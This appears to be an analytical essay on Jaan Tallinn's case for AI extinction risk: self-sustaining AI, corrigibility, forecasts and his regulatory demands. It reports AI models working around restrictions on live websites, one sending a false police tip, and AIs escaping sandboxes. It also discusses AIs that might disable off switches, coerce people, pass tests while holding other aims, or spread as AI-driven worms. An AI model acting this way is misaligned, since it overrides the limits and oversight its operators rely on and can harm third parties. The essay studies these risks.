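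Drexler accepts the loop in step 2 but removes the agent that is the concern in step 3. Tallinn likes this model, and in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019) he used it to argue that there is no sharp line between people developing AI and AI developing itself, because people and AI already work as one system. The model makes a single AI with a single wrong goal less likely, but it helps less against the empty company, which could consist entirely of services that each do their job well while nobody checks what the whole company is doing.

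### How long until AI can keep itself running?

Tallinn's self-sustaining AI would not depend on people, which makes step 4 far more demanding than automating an office. Even an AI company with no staff would still depend on millions of people outside it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, uses almost the same idea in *Self-sufficient AI*, which describes a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years.

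In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree about almost every part of that forecast. If a plague killed everyone, the AIs would have to run the power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thinks they will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that AIs will never be able to do it.

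Lee's case rests on how badly robots compare with human bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week can't replace a worker. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects that producing the hundred million or billion robots required will take ten to twenty years. He also thinks much of what chip makers know isn't in any textbook. If they all disappeared and left their machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

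Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so progress in AI would make existing robots much more useful. Chip factories can't keep up with demand, which gives companies a strong reason to train AI on the skills of factory workers. She also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI would skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines based on biology.

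Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will spread slowly, because getting an economy to use a technology is a different process from inventing it and depends on how fast people and institutions can change. For example, factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it. Tallinn gave this argument some support on Manifold when he said the war in Iran had set back plans for data centres in the Middle East.

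This is the strongest objection to Tallinn's timeline. Lee's estimates look more cautious than Cotra's for good reason, because nobody has yet automated even one complete supply chain from the mine to the finished chip. But it is a weaker objection to step 4, since factories did eventually electrify, and an AI that ran its own industry would not have to persuade reluctant managers to adopt new methods.

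People could also lose much of their leverage before AI becomes fully self-sustaining. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it running. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough people to bribe or coerce. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher, because somebody has to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the 1 percent of the work that robots can't.

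### Trading with ants

Tallinn answers the suggestion that AI might pay people who remain useful by saying that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disputes the reasoning behind this comparison in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). She argues that ants could do valuable work for people, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, but people don't hire them because they can't explain the job to ants or agree on a price with them. AI can talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't exist.

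Economists have a further argument, comparative advantage, which shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI's machines can make 100 circuit boards or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make a tenth of a board or do one repair. The AI gives up one board for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a board. If the AI gives the person half a board per repair, both gain.

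Grace and the economists are right that being worse at everything doesn't make people worthless, but the theory doesn't rule out wages too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The theory also holds only if each side keeps what it owns. If an AI could take the land that feeds a worker and use it to run machines that do a hundred times the work, it would gain more by taking the land than by trading with the worker. So trade protects people only while they can enforce their property rights, and in Tallinn's story they have lost that power by the time robots guard the data centres.

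### Why the aims might be wrong

None of this would matter much if the AI cared about people, but Tallinn doubts that it would, because of how companies make it. Programmers write the rules of a conventional program and can look up why it did something. A language model consists of billions of numbers that an automated process adjusts, first to make the model better at predicting text and then to raise the scores its answers get. Nobody writes down the model's aims. Testers then examine what Tallinn calls an "alien that has stepped out of the machine".

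The scores depend on what the model does, not on why it does it. A model that cares about people and one that has only learned what testers like could behave identically in every test, then differently in a situation nobody tested. Tallinn calls the worst case "pulling an evolution", which means applying a lot of computing power to a simple procedure and getting something powerful that nobody understands. Evolution selected human ancestors for spreading their genes, but many people now use contraception to avoid having children.

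The analogy shows that training can produce the wrong aims, but not how often it does. In 2021 Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that unaligned AI is plausibly easier to build than aligned AI, so a civilisation barely clever enough to build either will probably build the unaligned kind first. This argument leaves out that companies can keep testing and retraining, and that evolution involved no attempt to make anyone care about it.

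*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) bears directly on step 3. It reports that Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody intended, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The models were not trying to survive or gain power, and they depended on people for everything. But the report shows that current training does not reliably make AI respect limits, even at a company that tries hard to do so.

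Kutasov and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training was unlike the test, so the models had apparently learned something more general than the right answers. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like the test, the models did better on the test but not in separate audits. The success of the advice training is evidence against the idea that good aims are such a small share of possible aims that training could produce them only by luck. The evidence is limited, because nobody can run the same experiment on an AI that outperforms its testers. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

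Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem arises only with the wrong kind of AI. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on AI with a model of the physical world. He wants such systems to plan actions towards a set objective, within guardrails that their designers build in. On Manifold, Tallinn said LeCun had moved from dismissing all risk to saying something like "nothing bad will happen in five years", but admitted he didn't know LeCun's latest position.

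LeCun's design would answer part of Tallinn's complaint, because somebody would choose the objective. But a guardrail against hurting people works only if the system can recognise when someone is about to get hurt. That ability is the most important part of the design, and the system would still have to learn it from data.

### Pulling the plug

Tallinn's remark on Edge about AI disabling its off switch applies even to an AI with no survival instinct. It bears on the most common reply to him, that people can always switch a machine off. Suppose an AI runs a factory and tries to maximise output. Switching it off would cut output to zero, so a plan that keeps the switch out of people's reach scores higher than one that doesn't. The same is true of almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Researchers call the opposite property corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or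 shut it down. Tallinn thinks corrigibility matters because engineers normally improve a technology by fixing the faults of the previous version, which they can do only if that version doesn't prevent it.

The argument applies only to an AI that plans ahead, knows about the switch and can interfere with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems lack the capabilities for a serious loss of control, though they are improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

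To explain why self-sustaining AI would be hard to stop, Tallinn also compares it to COVID. People tried to pull the plug on the virus, he told Hsu, and "it's still going". But the virus is not self-sustaining in his sense, since it can't reproduce without hosts. The comparison better supports a different worry, that something can become hard to stop while it still depends completely on people.

A software version of this already exists in the laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter a prototype computer virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers to work out how to spread further. No company could stop it by switching off its own servers. But people still make, power and repair every machine it runs on, so it is a long way from step 4. An AI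 that depended on people in this way could not outlast them, so if it could plan, it would have a reason to keep them alive.

Even if people are able to shut down a dangerous AI, someone has to be willing to do it. After the incidents with real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a relatively small sacrifice. Shutting down a profitable model while competitors kept theirs running would be a much harder decision. When people used to ask Tallinn why nobody would just turn a dangerous AI off, he compared the situation to nuclear weapons, which frighten everyone but which no country wants to be the first to give up.

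## How his estimates and wording changed, 2009 to 2026

Tallinn's argument contains no dates or probabilities, so readers have to look to his interviews for how soon he expects trouble and how likely he thinks it is. Since he took up the subject in 2009, he has made four kinds of statement that are easy to confuse: timelines, his own probabilities of disaster, other people's probabilities, and warnings about what will happen unless people act. An example of the third kind is his 2023 remark, quoted by the campaign group PauseAI, that he had met nobody in AI labs who put the risk from training the next model below 1 percent.

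| Year | Source | What he said | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Edge | Humanity needs answers "in a decade or two" | Timeline (a deadline for research) |
| 2019 | Palladium | Median date for general AI in the 2040s; more than 1 percent within ten years | Timeline |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute | AI is an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years" | Timeline (for the danger) |
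| 2023 | PauseAI | Nobody he had met in AI labs put the next model's risk below 1 percent | Reported from others |
| 2024 | Manifold | Did not dispute the host's "years" instead of decades | Timeline |
| April 2026 | Manifold | "Probably years, not decades" | Timeline |
| April 2026 | Manifold | About 80 percent doomed if he stopped working on the problem | Probability of disaster, in a hypothetical world |
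| December 2026 | Dina | "Extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control | Conditional warning |

### A shorter timeline

In 2015 Tallinn said on Edge that humanity needed answers to old questions in philosophy, written as computer code, within a decade or two. That was a deadline for research, but it suggests he thought AI might need the answers between about 2025 and 2035. He also called himself "much more calm" about AI, without saying whether he meant calmer than before or than other people. He thought this might be because he had spent more time with AI developers and knew they were well-meaning.

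In 2019, Tallinn told Palladium that his median date for general AI, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person, was in the 2040s, provided no other disaster stopped progress first. He also said he couldn't put the chance of it arriving within ten years below 1 percent. That was a very low floor for someone with his median. If the median is 2045 and the chance is the same every year, there is about a 23 percent chance within ten years. For the ten-year figure to be anywhere near 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to start much lower and rise steeply.

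In the same interview he joked that humanity's remaining time might be better counted in processor cycles than in years, because faster computers help researchers have ideas sooner. A sceptic at DeepMind had once told him that it felt as if 300 years were left, because each experiment took a week, but had later changed his mind. In 2021 Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that people who trained large networks saw no diminishing returns from extra computing power. This worried him, because diminishing returns would have been a sign that something fundamental was still missing.

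On the Manifold podcast in spring 2024, Hsu said they both thought general AI could be years away instead of decades. Tallinn didn't object, and when Hsu asked how he felt, he said "Anxious". He thought AI already met the weakest definitions of general AI and mainly lacked long-term planning. Two years later he made the same estimate himself, adding that he was not 90 percent sure of any such claim.

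AI progress explains most of this change. In 2019 the best language models struggled to stay coherent for a page, and by 2024 Tallinn had used one to configure his firewall. For his latest timeline, he says he mostly defers to *AI 2027*, so it is not independent evidence. Forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published that scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

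### Different words for different listeners

Tallinn's central comparison has hardly changed. In 2015 he warned that people could end up like gorillas, in a world run by something smarter. He used gorillas again in the 2018 Popular Science profile, and by 2026 he was using ants and rabbits.

How he leads people to that comparison has changed much more. In the 2018 profile he said he had no interest in AI's near-term risks. He called the other existential risks "gateway drugs" because people who worried about climate change or engineered diseases might go on to worry about AI.

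He did take some of those other risks seriously. In 2020 he named AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns" as the dangers that worried him most, and in 2021 he ranked them in that order for the Future of Life Institute. He included the third because the first two ideas are less than a century old, so the next century might produce another. He left nuclear war off the list because enough people would plausibly survive to rebuild, and climate change because he thought it probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence within 50 years. He put AI first partly because aligned AI would make the other risks more manageable, while preventing an engineered plague would not reduce the risk from AI. That reason for working on AI first would hold even if a plague were somewhat more likely.

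In the same interview he described the adoption of AI as delegation. He said that every leader has delegated a task and seen it go wrong, and that AI is a non-human delegate that keeps getting more competent. He liked this description because it was neutral and "not very science fictiony". He had recently spent two years on an expert group advising the European Commission, where people who studied existing AI and people who worried about future AI had argued unproductively. He therefore had good reason to want a description that both sides could use.

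By April 2026 Tallinn had given up on the gateway approach. When Hsu asked him on Manifold whether public worry about jobs might lead to worry about extinction, he said it might a little, but that people should say what they are actually worried about while admitting that the other problems matter too. He also said that talking to legislators "really hasn't gone far with this US administration", so he was turning to the public in the hope that voters would demand rules.

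### The number he won't give

In the same episode, an interviewer asked Tallinn for his P(doom). He declined to give one, saying that committing to a number in public could create a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own efforts to lower it. But he said that if he dropped AI risk completely and spent his time on something like dancing, people would probably be about 80 percent doomed.

Taken literally, the 80 percent figure nearly reveals the estimate he wanted to withhold, because the imaginary world differs from the real one only in what he does. If he believes his work removes a tenth of the risk, his estimate for the real world is 72 percent. For that estimate to be 20 percent, he would have to believe his work removes three-quarters of the risk. That seems unlikely, since he also said it is much easier to be sure of having an impact than of having a good one. He was probably improvising,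 and the 80 percent is only a rough sign that he thinks disaster is likely by default.

Tallinn did not explain how an estimate could be self-fulfilling. People who work on AI safety might give up if they think disaster is nearly certain. A government that thinks nobody can stop superhuman AI might decide to build it first. But a high estimate could also frighten people into acting, which would help his campaign for rules.

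The main objection to withheld and hypothetical numbers is that nobody can score them. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Nobody can score the 80 percent this way, because Tallinn has not stopped working on AI risk.

An ordinary P(doom) isn't much easier to score. If people are still here in 2100, someone who said 80 percent by that date gets a squared error of 0.64, and someone who said 10 percent gets 0.01. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Scoring could therefore only count against Tallinn, so his reluctance is understandable.

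Forecasts of earlier events are a fairer test. In 2024 he told Hsu that the most plausible warning shot would be an AI hacking out of the data centre where a company was training it. By April 2026 he could point to several AIs that had escaped from sandboxes, the restricted environments in which companies test them. Those escapes were milder than the one he described, so he deserves partial credit.

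His 2023 remark about AI labs is hard to check too. The people he meets are not a random sample, since those who worry about AI have more reason to talk to him. Companies have trained many models since then without killing everyone, but that is weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent. If ten models each carried that risk, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of surviving all of them. In May 2023 Tallinn also signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a probability.

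### Other people's figures

Tallinn's 80 percent is far above most well-known estimates, but those are estimates of different things. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. He has also said that his own impression is above 50 percent and that he lowers it because other informed people are less worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts a 25 percent chance on AI going "really badly", according to StationLM's *The Last Invention*. Going "really badly" could include disasters that most people survive.

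Hinton and Amodei gave figures for the real world, where many people are working on the problem. Their figures could be compatible with Tallinn's if he meant an imaginary world where everybody had stopped that work, but he described only himself stopping.

Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much lower estimates. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. These forecasts are old, and most predate ChatGPT, but more than one kind of AI progress would have to surprise the superforecasters before their estimates came close to 80 percent.

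More recently, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Tallinn has not defined his milestone so precisely, and an AI could transform AI research long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. The disagreement matters more for step 4, because self-sustaining AI would also need to do physical work. Someone who accepts the panel's dates therefore has little reason to expect it within a few years. But the panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI published the data showing that its progress had sped up.

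### What he told the BBC

In December 2026 Tallinn gave Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC his starkest warning. Dina reported that he expects extinction in the next few years if people do not keep AI under control. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reported his warning that AI could cause extinction in that time unless governments act. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reported nearly the same warning.

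The first claim covers only what happens after people lose control, and leaves open how likely that is. The second covers the whole argument and its timing, but the word "could" makes it much weaker. In his own words, quoted by several outlets, no government had realised what, unless it acted, was "actually going to happen in the next few years". He didn't say "could" there, so he apparently expects something terrible on the present course.

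The subheading of The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) said "the next five years", but the article itself said "the next few years". Nothing in the quotations supports the more exact figure.

Tallinn already supported a scenario with an ending in which nearly everyone dies in 2030, so the interview doesn't show that he suddenly became more pessimistic between April and December. His warning is also consistent with his rule about self-fulfilling prophecies, because it is conditional and so gives people something to do. But it has the same weakness as the 80 percent figure. If governments impose some rules and nobody dies, Tallinn can say the rules worked, and his critics can say there was never any danger.

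### From counting chips to halting training

Tallinn's requests have become more demanding over time. In 2019 he told Palladium that governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power, as they do nuclear materials, but he did not ask them to start. He said that algorithms are hard to regulate, but that satellites can help observers estimate how many processors a data centre has and how much energy it uses.

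In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. Tallinn said on Manifold in 2026 that the organisers had included a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. If so, the letter's failure doesn't show that he misjudged the labs.

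In 2024 he called frontier experiments, the training runs for the most capable models, "completely reckless". He worried about what might happen during a run, which can last for months. Training data include information about breaking into computers, and he thought some passages might prompt a model to simulate an agent that tries to escape. He admitted he was speculating, but said nobody could guarantee it wasn't happening. One of his remedies was a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving digitally signed permits. He took the idea from biologists who make engineered organisms depend on a chemical that nature doesn't supply. He also wanted certificates for data centres, limits on how fast AI can run, and laws making companies liable for harm.

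In October 2025 the institute's superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In December 2026 Tallinn asked governments for a temporary halt to training new models, this time because AI was helping to build more capable AI. He told the BBC that "that process needs to stop". This is a better argument for a halt than the one he gave in 2024, because AI companies openly use AI in this way.

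He had also lost faith in what good people can do inside the companies. In 2019 he vouched for the safety staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, but by 2026 he thought competition left the companies without "much free will", so he now addresses governments. Yet in 2019 he had said that if general AI was only ten years away, it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get governments up to speed, which would make his current appeal to them too late. He answered in 2024 that each impressive new model uses up some of the remaining time but also makes politicians more willing to act. The US government's decision to block the release of an Anthropic model partly supports this, though stopping a release is much easier than stopping training.

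A halt would also be harder to define now than in 2019. Dina reports that an Anthropic co-founder said most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which is the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. A ban on training above that threshold would not cover those models. Kaplan has argued that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. A halt on all training would avoid both problems, but governments would have to check inside data centres to enforce it, and Tallinn pointed out in 2019 that it is hard to monitor what processors are running.
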